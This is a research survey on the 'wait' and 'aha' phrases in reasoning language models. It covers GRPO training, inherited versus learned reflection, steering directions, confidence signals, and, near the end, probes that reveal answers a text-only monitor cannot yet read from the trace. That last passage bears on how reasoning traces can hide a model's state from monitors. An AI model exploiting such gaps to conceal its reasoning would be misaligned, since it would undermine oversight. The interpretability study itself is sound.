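Here $\rho_i$ is the probability of solution $i$ under the updated model, divided by its probability under the model that generated it. Clipping removes the gain from pushing this ratio too far in one update. The KL penalty, $D_i$, measures how far the model has moved from a reference model. DeepSeek gave the penalty a small weight, $\beta=0.001$, and replaced the reference model with the latest version every 400 steps, so over 10,400 steps the penalty did little to keep R1-Zero's behavior close to its base model's.

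Liu and colleagues point out that GRPO in its usual form also divides each solution's contribution by its length, so each token in solution $i$ carries a weight of $A_i/|o_i|$, where $|o_i|$ is the number of tokens. This favours short solutions among the correct ones and long solutions among the wrong ones, because a longer wrong solution spreads the penalty over more tokens. R1-Zero's wrong answers to the MATH problems were about 1.65 times as long as its correct ones. If the same ratio held in the group of eight, a "wait" that appeared in one correct and three wrong solutions would be reinforced overall instead of breaking even, and it would take about five wrong solutions to cancel out a correct one.

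To test the effect, they trained the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B with GRPO and with a corrected version that doesn't divide by length or by the standard deviation. Under GRPO, answers kept getting longer even after the reward had begun to level off. The corrected version largely prevented this and made wrong answers much shorter, without hurting accuracy. The growth in length, which many researchers had taken as a sign of deeper reasoning, was thus partly a by-product of the formula. It is unclear how far this applies to R1-Zero, since the formula DeepSeek published for it doesn't divide by length.

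### Reflection before any reinforcement learning

Within days of R1-Zero's release, several groups reported aha moments in much smaller models trained the same way. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), who later analysed GRPO, suspected that the base models already reflected before reinforcement learning. In a pilot study published in February 2025, *There May Not be Aha Moment in R1-Zero-like Training*, they gave 500 MATH problems to base models from five families, with eight attempts at each of ten sampling temperatures. Every family except Llama produced phrases such as "recheck", "try again" or "let's think again". The team did not count "wait", because the word may appear for other reasons, so the study is evidence about reflective phrases in general rather than "wait" in particular.

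Much of this reflection achieved little. In answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the team found reflections that confirmed a right answer or corrected a wrong one, one that changed a correct $x=12$ to $x=4$, and others that repeated themselves without making progress. The team calls reflection superficial if it doesn't lead to a better solution. In the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, most of the reflective phrases occurred in wrong answers, but this isn't strong evidence that they were useless. In the team's later tests, the same model with the same prompt template solved only 33% of the problems in the MATH500 benchmark, so most phrases of any kind would have occurred in wrong answers.

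The pilot study also examined a pattern that others had taken for an aha moment, in which answers first get shorter during training and then suddenly longer. The team trained Qwen2.5-3B on Countdown puzzles, with a reward of 0 for an unreadable answer, 0.1 for a readable but wrong one, and 1 for a correct one. Until step 88, the model's answers shrank because the easiest reward to get was the 0.1, which it could get by finishing within the limit. After that, it got more reward by trying more combinations before it answered, so its answers grew again. Liu, Chen and colleagues therefore attributed the sudden increase to the reward rather than to the emergence of reflection. In another run, on MATH problems, the number of reflective phrases didn't rise and fall with the length of the answers.

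Despite its title, the pilot study gives reinforcement learning a substantial role. The base model already retried and rechecked its work, often without benefit, and the team describes the training as turning superficial reflection into effective reflection.

The pilot study hadn't covered DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model from which DeepSeek trained R1-Zero. Liu and colleagues tested it in March on 500 MATH problems, using R1-Zero's prompt template. A fair number of its answers contained self-reflection, and the examples they print include both kinds of phrase.

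The "Aha!" appears in a problem about a sum of terms like $1/(\sin 45^\circ \sin 46^\circ)$. The base model writes down the identity for $\sin 3a$, adds "Aha! I can use this", and tries to extend the identity to $\sin(a+2b)$, where it holds only if $a=b$. (The usual solution splits each term into a difference of cotangents, nearly all of which cancel.) The "wait" appears in a problem about Pascal's triangle. The model writes the stage direction "awkward silence", then "Wait, I'm overthinking", and then a correct formula for the number of entries in the first $n$ rows. People write stage directions like that in online chat but not in mathematics, which suggests that the model picked up the habit from chat text.

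Reinforcement learning therefore didn't have to invent either phrase for R1-Zero, though it may have amplified them. The examples show that the base model can write "aha" and "wait", but not how often it does, because the team's keyword counts included neither word. The examples are consistent with DeepSeek's finding that "wait" was nearly absent at the start of training.

R1-Zero reflected more often than its base model, but the reflection did not always help. The team took the questions on which R1-Zero had reflected at least once in eight attempts, generated 100 answers to each, and compared the accuracy of those with and without reflection. On nearly half of the questions, the reflective answers were no more accurate.

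### Tracing "wait" through 120 models

In *Inherited, Not Invented*, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) measured how often 120 models write "wait" before and after each stage of training, which the earlier studies had not done. They counted every spelling of the word in answers to MATH-500 problems and treated it as absent if it occurred less than once per 20,000 tokens.

Eighteen of the models were the product of zero-RL on a base model that lacked the word. Their accuracy rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, yet in 17 of the 18 "wait" stayed below the threshold. "Hmm", "hold on" and "let me check" didn't take its place. The contrast is clearest among models that other developers trained from the same base, Qwen2.5-32B:

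| Model trained from Qwen2.5-32B | Training | Accuracy (%) | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | Zero-RL | 91.4 | Below 0.01 |
| SimpleRL-Zoo 32B | Zero-RL | 83.8 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Fine-tuning on R1's traces | 89.5 | 3.25 |
| QwQ-32B | Initial "cold start", then reinforcement learning | 89.6 | 4.42 |

Open-Reasoner-Zero wrote "wait" four times in about 2.4 million tokens and still scored slightly higher than the two models that use it constantly.

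Part of the accuracy gains came from learning to cope with the prompt template. Qwen2.5-32B scored 10.8% with Open-Reasoner-Zero's template but 35.8% with another. Liu and colleagues found an extreme case in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which solved none of the MATH500 problems with R1-Zero's template and 69% with no template. This doesn't affect the finding that "wait" was absent, but the gains are weaker evidence than they seem of how much reasoning a model can learn without the word.

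The selection of models and runs also matters. Eight of the nine base models in the count come from Alibaba's Qwen family, and the ninth is from the French company Mistral. Kou and colleagues also excluded runs whose accuracy fell well below the developers' published figures, a rule they added after seeing some of those low scores. With those runs included, the result is 22 of 23, so the rule made little difference.

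The Mistral model shows that the absence of "wait" doesn't mean a model isn't checking its work. Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleRL-Zoo*, trained it and had GPT-4o label the behaviour in its answers to olympiad problems. Verification and backtracking rose from almost 0% of answers to about 50%. In one example, the trained model puts its first solution back into the original expression, finds that it fails, writes "let's try another possibility" and reaches the right answer. Kou and colleagues found only seven matches for "wait" in 1.5 million tokens from this model, and the few genuine uses were all "But wait!" after the final answer. Of all the results in these studies, this comes closest to reflection emerging from scratch.

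Zeng and colleagues argue more generally that reflective keywords track reflection only weakly. Automatic labels can also be unreliable. Kou and colleagues compared two judge models, neither of them GPT-4o, with human annotators on 60 sentences from before and after another model's reinforcement learning. One judge's labels showed that revisions had become rarer, while the humans' labels showed that they had become more common.

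### How "wait" gets in

OLMo-3, the successor to the OLMo-2 models, is the best model for tracing when "wait" became common, because its developers released checkpoints from every stage of training. At the end of pretraining, the main stage of text prediction, the model with 7 billion parameters wrote "wait" 0.04 times per 1,000 tokens. By the end of mid-training, a later stage of text prediction on selected data, which here included reasoning traces, the rate was 4.03, about a hundred times as high. A panel of annotators read 27 occurrences from each stage and judged 2 from pretraining and 15 from mid-training to be reflective.

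The timing suggests that "wait" came from the traces, but doesn't prove it. Mid-training also raised the model's accuracy from 0.1% to 35.7%, so the model learned to solve problems and to write "wait" in the same stage. Nobody removed the traces and repeated the stage to see whether the word still appeared.

Comparisons with other models point the same way. Developers fine-tuned 14 models on traces, starting from a base without "wait", and 13 of them adopted the word. The exception, NVIDIA's OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B, learned from a later version of R1 and tends to open its sentences with "but" and "perhaps". Essential AI tested the OLMo-2 family by supplying the word "Wait,". On its own, the family's 7-billion-parameter base model writes "wait" only 0.16 times per 1,000 tokens, and the chat models trained from it never do. A model can therefore make sensible use of a supplied "wait" without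 having any strong tendency to write one.

General-Reasoner, trained from Qwen3-4B-Base, was the only zero-RL run that produced "wait". Its base model wrote the word once in 434,190 tokens. After training, the model wrote it 0.29 times per 1,000 tokens, more than a hundred times as often, mostly to correct itself, as in "Wait, there's a discrepancy here."

In terms of the group of eight, this is what we would expect if a very rare word came up a few times in successful solutions and training then made it more common. Kou and colleagues suggest that the word was latent in the base model. Qwen3's pretraining included a stage with extra reasoning data, but its developers haven't made clear whether that data contained traces. Luck or the details of the recipe must also have mattered. The same recipe on the larger Qwen3-14B-Base ended at a rate of 0.04. When the researchers applied their own recipe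 to Qwen3-4B-Base, the rate rose to 0.08 by step 100, was the same at step 200, and fell to 0.03 by step 400.

That exception is especially relevant to R1-Zero, because its base model could write "wait" but seldom did, and its training run was far larger than those in most attempts to copy it. Kou and colleagues tested reinforcement learning only on mathematics problems in English, using models with up to 32 billion parameters, while R1-Zero has 671 billion. Their map doesn't include R1-Zero's base model. They also cite Ring-Zero, a zero-RL project that trained a trillion-parameter model. Its team reported that self-verification emerged, but not how often the base model had already written "wait". Kou and colleagues' results make pure invention unlikely for R1-Zero but don't rule it out.

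### What happens to an inherited "wait"

Reinforcement learning can make a model use a word such as "wait" more often if the model already uses it. OLMo-3's developers also released a zero-RL model, with checkpoints from its training. Its rate of "wait" began at 4.9 per 1,000 tokens, peaked at 17.0 at step 1,900 and ended at 12.4. In a similar run on Xiaomi's MiMo-7B, the rate rose from 4.95 to 6.62. These rates depend on how researchers sample the text. At a lower temperature, OLMo-3's final checkpoint wrote "wait" 76.5 times per 1,000 tokens, and 29% of its answers reached the length limit.

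OLMo-3 also used "wait" more loosely as its run went on. At the start, 89% of the occurrences had the form "Wait," with a capital letter and a comma, but by the end only 37.5% did. Chains such as "Wait, wait" (R1-Zero's best-known passage has one) nearly doubled as a share of occurrences, and sentences that opened with the word shrank from an average of 11.8 words to 6.1. On one problem, the base model used the word 10 times and the final model used it 36 times in a somewhat longer answer. The base model used it to check its work, as in "Wait, is that correct?", while the final model wrote "Wait, 2 is 2/1." without reconsidering anything.

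Reinforcement learning does not always amplify "wait". Kou and colleagues ran GRPO themselves from the same OLMo-3 base, and without a KL penalty, the rate of "wait" after 400 steps was 0.81 times the starting rate. With a small penalty, the result was ambiguous. In the developers' run, the rate had reached 1.58 times its starting value by the same step.

In their most revealing experiment, they trained a model to use "wait" when it had not used the word before. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 512 correct traces whose sentences opened with "Wait,", after which the model wrote the word 7.52 times per 1,000 tokens. They had predicted that reinforcement learning would amplify it, but after 400 steps "wait" did not occur once in about 3 million tokens, while accuracy rose from 41.0% to 77.6%.

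Answer length could have explained the drop, because almost half of the fine-tuned model's answers had hit the limit of 3,072 tokens and received no reward. The researchers repeated the experiment with a limit of 8,192 tokens and counted only finished answers. "Wait," still fell from 7.45 per 1,000 tokens to less than 0.01. When they planted the neutral opener "Next," instead, about 12% of it remained after training. The training therefore removed most of any planted opener, but it removed more of "Wait," than of "Next,".

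By the rule from the group of eight, answers with fewer planted "Waits" must on the whole have done better. Kou and colleagues argue that GRPO reinforces a link between a word and a useful move that follows it, such as a recheck that catches an error. If so, the planted "Wait," may have been erased because it mostly just began a sentence, with no useful move attached. OLMo-3 had probably been trained on long traces in which the word often introduced a real check. Nobody has tested this explanation, which would require a second set of planted traces in which each "Wait," leads to a correction.

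### Could reinforcement learning still teach a model when to write it?

Defenders of an aha moment can accept nearly all of this. They can argue that the model inherits the word but learns when to use it through reinforcement learning, and that learning when to use it is the real discovery. According to Kou and colleagues, a 2026 comparison of models by Venhoff and colleagues supports this view. It suggests that a model learns through reinforcement learning when to use mechanisms its base model already has, while fine-tuning on traces adds new ones.

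GRPO could teach timing even though it gives every word in a solution the same score. Here is an example with invented numbers, in which the group's average success is again 25%. After a line with a slip, suppose that the model ends up right 20% of the time if it writes "Wait" and 5% of the time if it carries on. Both figures are below average, so both choices have a negative expected advantage:

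$$\frac{0.20-0.25}{0.433}\approx -0.12\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{0.05-0.25}{0.433}\approx -0.46$$

But the probabilities of all possible next words must add up to 1, so when training pushes harder against carrying on after a slip, "Wait" becomes more likely there. If the model ends up right 30% of the time after a sound line, whether it carries on or writes "Wait", training doesn't make either choice more likely. Over many thousands of groups, the model could learn to write "Wait" after slips without anyone marking them.

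The same arithmetic also predicts overuse. An unnecessary "Wait" after a correct line is discouraged only if it makes the answer too long, and a change that makes the word more likely after mistakes can easily make it more likely elsewhere. OLMo-3's run fits both predictions. In the test with planted errors, the word became better at distinguishing faulty steps from correct ones, but it also appeared more often after correct ones. Actual revision seems to have increased too. In the comparison with human annotators, the share of sentences that revised something rose from 1.3% to 15.9%, though with only 60 sentences the second figure could be anywhere between about 4% and 36%.

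Reinforcement learning may do more than teach a model when to check its work. Zeng and colleagues gave the trained Mistral-Small-24B and its base model up to 128 tries at each competition problem and counted a problem as solved if any try succeeded. The trained model stayed 13 to 30 percentage points ahead. If the base model had lacked only a sense of when to check its work, the extra tries should have helped it find more of the solutions and narrowed the gap.

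The reply is weaker for models like DeepSeek-R1, which were trained on traces before reinforcement learning. One version of OLMo-3 has a similar history, and its rate of "wait" rose only from 3.9 to 4.5 per 1,000 tokens during reinforcement learning. The model's ability to tell faulty steps from sound ones also changed less than in the zero-RL run. Fine-tuning had already determined most of how this model used the word before reinforcement learning began.

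Researchers have barely examined "Aha!" itself. The list of markers that Kou and colleagues tracked includes "oh" but not "aha", and the case for inheritance rests on the one printed example from DeepSeek-V3-Base. The argument about timing is also harder to make for "Aha!". A well-placed "Wait" can lead the model to fix a solution that has gone wrong, so training can reinforce it for that effect. An "Aha!" that comes after the useful idea, or just before an idea that was coming anyway, would be reinforced only because it tends to appear in successful solutions.

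Newer base models make it harder to study whether reinforcement learning invents these expressions. All four Qwen3.5 base models in the survey write "wait" between 0.93 and 1.96 times per 1,000 tokens before any later training, so reinforcement learning on them can show only how the use of an inherited word changes.

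## What inside a model leads it to write "Wait" or "Aha"?

A model learns to use the word "wait" in training, but that doesn't explain why the word is more probable after one line than after another. Researchers have investigated this by changing the preceding text and counting how often the word follows, or by changing the model's activations directly. Nearly all of their results concern revision markers such as "wait", and there is hardly any work on what precedes an "Aha!".

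### Planting an error and counting the "waits"

For each problem, Kou and colleagues took a series of correct steps, made a copy with one arithmetic error, and let the model continue both versions. They then checked whether "wait" appeared within two sentences. The versions differ only in the error, so a model that wrote "wait" after every long multiplication would do so equally often in both.

The hit rate is the share of faulty versions that the model follows with "wait". The false-alarm rate is the share of clean versions that it follows with "wait". For OLMo-3, before and after its zero-RL run, the figures were:

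| OLMo-3 | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 47.1% | 19.9% | 0.77 | 0.46 |
| After zero-RL | 73.7% | 25.4% | 1.29 | 0.01 |

The last two columns come from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people detect faint signals. The theory assumes that each case produces some amount of evidence for an error, and that the model writes "wait" when the evidence passes a threshold. If $z(p)$ is the point on a standard bell curve with a share $p$ of the area below it, then

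$$d'=z(\text{hit rate})-z(\text{false-alarm rate})$$

$$c=-\tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,z(\text{hit rate})+z(\text{false-alarm rate})\,]$$

The sensitivity, $d'$, is the distance between the average evidence in faulty cases and in clean ones, measured in standard deviations. It is zero if the word is no more likely after an error. The criterion, $c$, is how far the threshold lies above the midpoint between the two averages, so a higher value means the model needs more evidence to write the word. For the trained model, $z(0.737)$ is about 0.63 and $z(0.254)$ is about −0.66, which gives a $d'$ of 1.29.

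So the trained model separates errors from sound steps better, and it also writes "wait" on less evidence. By the formulas, if only the sensitivity had changed, the model would have written "wait" after about 57% of the faulty versions and 13% of the clean ones. The lower threshold raised both figures. Kou and colleagues had instead predicted that the word would lose its connection with errors as the model used it more.

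How much should a reader conclude from a "wait"? Suppose that 10% of the steps in a trace are wrong, so that the odds of an error are 1 to 9. A "wait" multiplies those odds by the hit rate divided by the false-alarm rate:

$$\frac{1}{9}\times\frac{0.737}{0.254}\approx\frac{2.9}{9}\approx 0.32$$

Odds of 0.32 are a probability of about 24%. A "wait" more than doubles the chance that the step before it is wrong, but about three out of four "waits" would still follow a sound step. In the invented example of worked solutions, which had the same share of faulty lines, the chance of an error before a "wait" was 69% for a model that recognised every slip.

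The same calculation for the base model gives 21%, so training made a "wait" only slightly stronger evidence of an error. The absence of a "wait" became more useful for ruling out an error. If none appears within two sentences, the chance of an error falls from 10% to 6.8% for the base model and to 3.8% for the trained model.

These figures may overstate how well the model notices its own mistakes, because the test covers only arithmetic errors that someone else planted. A number that the model would never have written may stand out more than a mistake of its own. Essential AI's base models, for example, recovered from planted errors much more often than from their own. Other revision markers are also weaker evidence of an error than "wait". When Kou and colleagues counted any of them, including "hmm" and "actually", the trained model's $d'$ was 1.09, and it produced a marker after 37.8%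 of the clean versions. In two OLMo models that had learned from traces before reinforcement learning, the same $d'$ rose from 0.82 to 1.02 in one and fell from 0.97 to 0.86 in the other. The value of a "wait" as evidence therefore has to be measured separately for each model.

Kou and colleagues consider two explanations for why a word becomes so frequent. It could be an honest report of errors that the model has become better at finding, or a ritual that training reinforced by accident and that does nothing. The rise in $d'$ counts against a pure ritual. Kou and colleagues also inserted "Wait," after correct steps to see whether the model would then revise them, but they could not measure the revisions reliably. Their judge model recognised only 27% of the revisions that human annotators saw, and only about 10% of the changes flagged by an automatic check for changed values were real.

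### How researchers steer a model

The planted errors show that something in the model responds to mistakes, but they don't identify it. Researchers usually look for it by steering, which means adding a direction to the model's activations. The direction is a list of several thousand numbers, one for each activation of a single token at a given layer.

The most common way to get a direction is to take a difference of means. The researcher collects the activations $\mathbf a_i$ at places where the model is about to backtrack, which form the set $D_+$, and compares them with the activations at all places, $D$:

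$$\mathbf v=\frac{1}{|D_+|}\sum_{i\in D_+}\mathbf a_i-\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{i\in D}\mathbf a_i$$

Suppose each activation is a list of only two numbers, the average activation before backtracking is (3, 1), and the overall average is (1, 1). The direction is the difference between these averages, (2, 0), and adding it to an activation of (0, 5) gives (2, 5). If the model backtracks more when researchers add the direction and less when they subtract it, the direction has a causal effect on backtracking, which a correlation alone could not establish.

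In *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) studied three models that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. The models worked on 500 tasks, and GPT-4o labelled the sentences in which they backtracked, expressed uncertainty, tested an example or brought in outside knowledge. The researchers computed a direction in the models' activations for each behaviour and estimated in which layer it had the greatest effect on the next token. On 50 new tasks, adding the backtracking direction made the models abandon their approach more often, and subtracting it made them do so less often. The uncertainty direction had the same kind of effect on how often they expressed uncertainty. The directions for different behaviours were mostly distinct.

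They computed these directions by averaging over the token before a labelled passage and up to ten tokens of the passage itself. This is a weakness because those tokens often include the "Wait". The resulting direction may partly represent a word the model has already written, and could increase backtracking simply by making that word more likely.

### A signal that the base model has but does not use

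Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, avoided this problem by taking activations from an earlier point. They studied the base model Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a version that DeepSeek fine-tuned on R1's traces. The best directions came from 13 to 8 tokens before the backtracking began, usually the start of the previous sentence. These directions produced more "wait" and "hmm" than those computed where the backtracking began.

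The researchers then ran the descendant's traces through both models and computed one direction from each model's activations at the tenth of 32 layers. The two directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.74 (1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones). Adding either direction to the descendant's activations made it backtrack, and the base model's direction worked about as well as the descendant's own. Neither direction made the base model backtrack.

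So when the base model reads such a trace, it already computes a signal that marks where the fine-tuned model is about to backtrack, but it doesn't backtrack in response. Fine-tuning on traces seems to have connected this existing signal to a new behaviour. Ward and colleagues call this repurposing.

They also checked whether the direction merely encodes the word "Wait", using the logit lens, which multiplies a direction by the matrix that the model uses to turn its final activations into a score for each token. The base model's direction did not noticeably favour tokens containing "wait" or "but". Directions from later layers did favour them but were less effective for steering, so the signal, whatever it represents, acts before the model has chosen a word.

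Adding random noise to the activations also made the descendant write "Wait" more often, apparently without making its text incoherent. The backtracking direction had a much larger effect. But noise contains no information about errors, so some "waits" may result from any disturbance of the activations.

The direction is also a poor detector of backtracking. It is present at a great many tokens, and the researchers found that the direction and backtracking can each occur without the other. They suspect it is one of several triggers. They studied only one pair of models and describe their result as an existence proof.

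### What if someone else supplied the timing?

If the base model already has useful signals and only fails to act on them, it might reason much better once something else tells it when to do what. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, built systems of this kind for nine pairs of models. Kou and colleagues cite this work to support the view that reinforcement learning teaches timing.

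In the combined system, the base model writes the text. Wherever the reasoning model would have written a different token, a classifier uses the reasoning model's activations to select one of 5 to 15 kinds of reasoning move. The software then steers the base model with a direction for that kind of move. The researchers trained these directions inside the base model rather than taking a difference of means.

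In the four pairs where the reasoning model was trained by zero-RL, steering the base model closed an average of about 76% of the accuracy gap between the two models. Qwen2.5-32B solved 69.5% of the GSM8K arithmetic problems alone and 95.5% with steering, against 97.2% for the reasoning model trained from it. The researchers steered only about 5 to 12% of the tokens in these pairs. When they replaced the steering directions with random ones of the same length in two of the pairs, the base model did worse than it did without steering.

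For four models distilled from R1, the combination closed only 11% of the gap. One of the four was the distilled Llama model that Ward and colleagues studied alongside its base model. For that pair, the combination performed about the same as the base model or slightly worse. This fits Ward and colleagues' finding that the Llama base model has a signal for backtracking but doesn't backtrack when steered. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that distillation gives a model new ways of reasoning, although they concede that they may have failed to find the right directions.

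The 76% is not evidence about "wait", however, because all four zero-RL models belong to the Open-Reasoner-Zero family, whose largest model almost never writes the word. Their base models may already be able to check their work and change course, but the result has little to do with announcing those steps. The base model also isn't solving the problems by itself, since the reasoning model has to run at every token for the software to compare the two models' predictions.

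### Several causes for the same word

In *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025) looked for many triggers at once, using the same pair of Llama models. They trained a crosscoder, which split both models' activations into 32,768 features, each with its own direction. They estimated how much each feature contributed to the probability of "wait" just before the word appeared. They kept the 50 features that raised the probability most and the 50 that lowered it most.

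To see what these features do, the researchers steered the reasoning model with each one while it looked for three primes that add up to 100. When they amplified one of the features that promote "wait", the model repeatedly wrote that it didn't know. The features that suppress "wait" had more varied effects. One sent the model back to the beginning of the problem, another led it into irrelevant recollections, and a third made it wrap up with an answer. Subtracting that third feature made the model write "Wait a second, hold on" and look for another possibility.

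Amplifying many of the promoting features quickly produced strings of "wait wait wait", and subtracting them removed the word. The researchers' best guess is that these features contribute to the word itself, but it is unclear whether they trigger any kind of reasoning.

A test on a single problem provides very little evidence. The overall check was only partly successful, because amplifying the features that promote "wait" slightly delayed the next "wait" on average instead of bringing it forward. The researchers attribute this to steering too strongly. In a larger test on 100 mathematics problems, they steered the first 100 tokens of each answer with one of four features. The feature behind "I don't know" cut accuracy from 81% to 61%, so that feature, at least, affects more than the model's choice of words. The other three left accuracy within three points of 81%.

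If these results hold up, a model may write "wait" when it is uncertain, or because of a feature that does little besides make that word likely. A reader who sees only the word can't tell which.

### Does low confidence trigger "Wait"?

In a person, "Wait" normally expresses a loss of confidence. *On the Interplay Between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the same holds for three 32-billion-parameter models: Olmo 3, Qwen 3 and a model distilled from R1. The paper focused on answer proposals, sentences where the model reaches an answer and could stop.

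The models usually kept going after proposing an answer. The next word was "Wait", "But", "Hmm" or something similar after 52% to 62% of the proposals that weren't the last, compared with at most 2% of those that were. But 84% to 89% of the traces contained only one answer, which the model proposed five to nine times on average.

To measure confidence, the researchers interrupted the trace after a proposal and added the beginning of a sentence in which the model rates its confidence from 0 to 9. They then averaged the ten possible ratings, weighted by the model's probability for each digit. The confidence direction is the mean activation for 100 proposals with high ratings minus the mean for 100 with low ratings. For comparison, they used final and earlier proposals to compute a commitment direction, which separates stopping from continuing.

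They then steered the models with each direction. In each cell below, the first figure is the effect of subtracting the direction and the second is the effect of adding it.

| Model | Direction | Change in probability of a backtracking word | Change in stated confidence (0–9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | Confidence | +0.36 / −0.22 | −3.5 / +1.2 |
| Olmo 3 | Commitment | +0.26 / −0.30 | −0.5 / +0.6 |
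| Qwen 3 | Confidence | +0.42 / −0.22 | −3.3 / +1.0 |
| Qwen 3 | Commitment | +0.40 / −0.24 | −0.6 / +0.6 |
| R1-Distill | Confidence | +0.40 / −0.34 | −5.2 / +0.9 |
| R1-Distill | Commitment | +0.43 / −0.38 | −0.3 / +0.3 |

Subtracting the confidence direction made a backtracking word 36 to 42 percentage points more likely. This is about as much as the commitment direction achieved, even though the researchers had computed the confidence direction without using any information about backtracking. (For each model, the table gives the best of five directions from different sets of problems, so the effects are probably a little flattering.)

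The reverse transfer failed. Subtracting the commitment direction lowered stated confidence only 6 to 19% as much as subtracting the confidence direction did. The effects of adding the directions are harder to compare because many ratings were already close to 9. The two directions are almost unrelated, with an average cosine similarity of 0.03. Under the logit lens, Olmo 3's confidence direction corresponds to words such as "flawless" at one end and "questionable" at the other. The end of the commitment direction associated with carrying on corresponds to "However" and "But".

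A natural interpretation is that confidence influences whether the model stops, but pushing the model towards stopping does not change its confidence. The effect also lasts beyond the next word. When the researchers kept adding the confidence direction after an early proposal, the models made about four fewer further proposals and wrote about 1,300 fewer tokens. Subtracting it led to nearly five more proposals and about 2,500 more tokens.

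Steering along the direction reduced backtracking more than confident wording did. Cheng and colleagues took early proposals that the model had followed with a backtracking word and replaced them with sentences that expressed confidence in the same answer. This hardly changed the probability of another backtracking word, while steering at a single token cut it by about half or more. Adding a confident sentence after the proposal worked better than replacing it and was the best way to make the model finish soon, but it still reduced backtracking less than steering did.

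Without any intervention, the link is much weaker. The correlation between stated confidence and stopping was only 0.15 across all proposals and 0.22 within a single trace. The highest possible correlation was about 0.6, because stopping is a yes-or-no outcome. In traces that ended in a wrong answer, the correlation across proposals was 0.01. A model's stated confidence is therefore of little use in predicting whether it will stop or go on to write "Wait".

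Reading the confidence direction from the activations works better. The further a proposal's activations lay along it, the less probable a backtracking word was (correlations between −0.46 and −0.68). The correlation with actual stopping was 0.49 in Olmo 3 and 0.64 in Qwen 3, but zero in the distilled model. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that steering shows what the direction can do, and that models may rely on it much less when they aren't steered. They also saw models stop without confidence, after writing about how much time they had already spent.

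### Almost nothing on "Aha!"

None of these experiments looked inside a model just before it wrote "Aha!" or "Now I see it". Neither did papers with "aha" in their titles, such as the one by Yang and colleagues. The newest of these, *AhaPro* (Guo, Qin and colleagues, 2026), relies entirely on visible text.

Guo and colleagues gave eleven models 400 rebus puzzles, in which pictures and the arrangement of letters stand for a word or phrase. They flagged a possible aha moment when a model wrote something like "wait" or "reconsider", noticed a conflict or switched to another answer. They counted the moment as substantive only if something identifiable prompted the model to revise the core of its earlier interpretation and the model cited evidence for the change. The share of flagged moments that were substantive ranged from 15% for Kimi K2.6 to 67% for GPT-5.6 Sol. So even judged by the text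 alone, an apparent aha moment is often not a substantive revision.

This doesn't show the internal causes, and Guo and colleagues don't assume that a trace matches the model's computation. For some models, they probably didn't have the full trace. OpenAI gives developers only summaries of its models' reasoning, and the recorded reasoning of GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 105 characters per puzzle, compared with about 19,200 for Kimi K3.

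Research on emotions may help explain why a model writes "Aha!" Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, found internal representations of emotion concepts in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's summary, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), suggests that a model trained to act as a human-like character might naturally develop machinery that emulates parts of human psychology. A representation of surprise or delight that became active just before "Aha!" would be a plausible trigger. But it might be equally active when the model writes dialogue for a delighted character in a story, so an experiment would have to compare the two cases.

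A researcher could also adapt the planted-error test to insight expressions by giving a model two versions of an unfinished solution, one with an extra line that helps the model find the key step and one with an equally long line that doesn't. Counting how often "Now I see it" follows each version would give a hit rate and a false-alarm rate. No one seems to have published such a test.

### A trigger does not make the word a self-report

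OLMo-3's "wait" could indicate a likely error in the text without describing the model's state, just as a spell-checker's red underline indicates a likely misspelling without describing the program's state. The planted-error test does not show that "wait" describes the model's state.

Cheng and colleagues come closest to showing that "Wait" is a self-report, in this case of low confidence. The direction they identified seems to represent confidence. Changing it changes how likely the model is to write "Wait", and it correlates with that probability even without steering. However, they identified it from the ratings a model gives when prompted, and those ratings are also text, which the model may have learned to produce without drawing on any internal state. The features that only produce "wait wait wait" are also a problem for this view, because a "Wait" that comes from one of them expresses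 no doubt.

The noise that Ward and colleagues added to a model's activations led it to write "wait". These "waits" were false alarms if the word is about mistakes in the text, but arguably correct if it is about the model's own condition, since the noise really had disturbed the activations. Ward and colleagues left this effect for future work.

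## Does the model's expected answer change when it announces a realisation?

A person who says "Now I see it" would usually have given a different answer a minute earlier, or none at all. Researchers can look for the same change in a model by finding out which answer it is heading for at each point in its reasoning trace. If the expected answer changes around the words "Now I see it", the phrase accompanies a real event in the computation. If the model had settled on its answer long before, the phrase came too late to mark the discovery. (A realisation can also supply a better reason for the same answer, which this kind of test would miss.)

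### How to track an answer before the model gives it

*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used three methods on DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B, which both answered four-option multiple-choice questions.

In forced answering, the researchers cut the trace off at some point and make the model give its final answer immediately. The probabilities it assigns to A, B, C and D are its prediction at that point.

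A probe can read the model's expected answer without interrupting it. For R1, an ordinary probe, which looks at one token at a time, was right only 32% of the time, when guessing would have scored about 28%. Boppana and colleagues therefore used an attention probe, which combines the activations of all the tokens so far and learns which to weight most heavily. It predicted R1's final answer with 88% accuracy on new questions, averaged over all positions in the trace. The information about R1's expected answer is apparently present at particular places in the trace rather than at every token.

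The third method uses only the text. A second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, served as a monitor. It read the trace up to a given point and named the option that R1 seemed to have chosen, or replied "N/A" if the text gave no sign of a choice. The researchers told it not to solve the question itself. When the probe can predict the answer and the monitor can't, R1 has information about its answer that isn't yet in the text.

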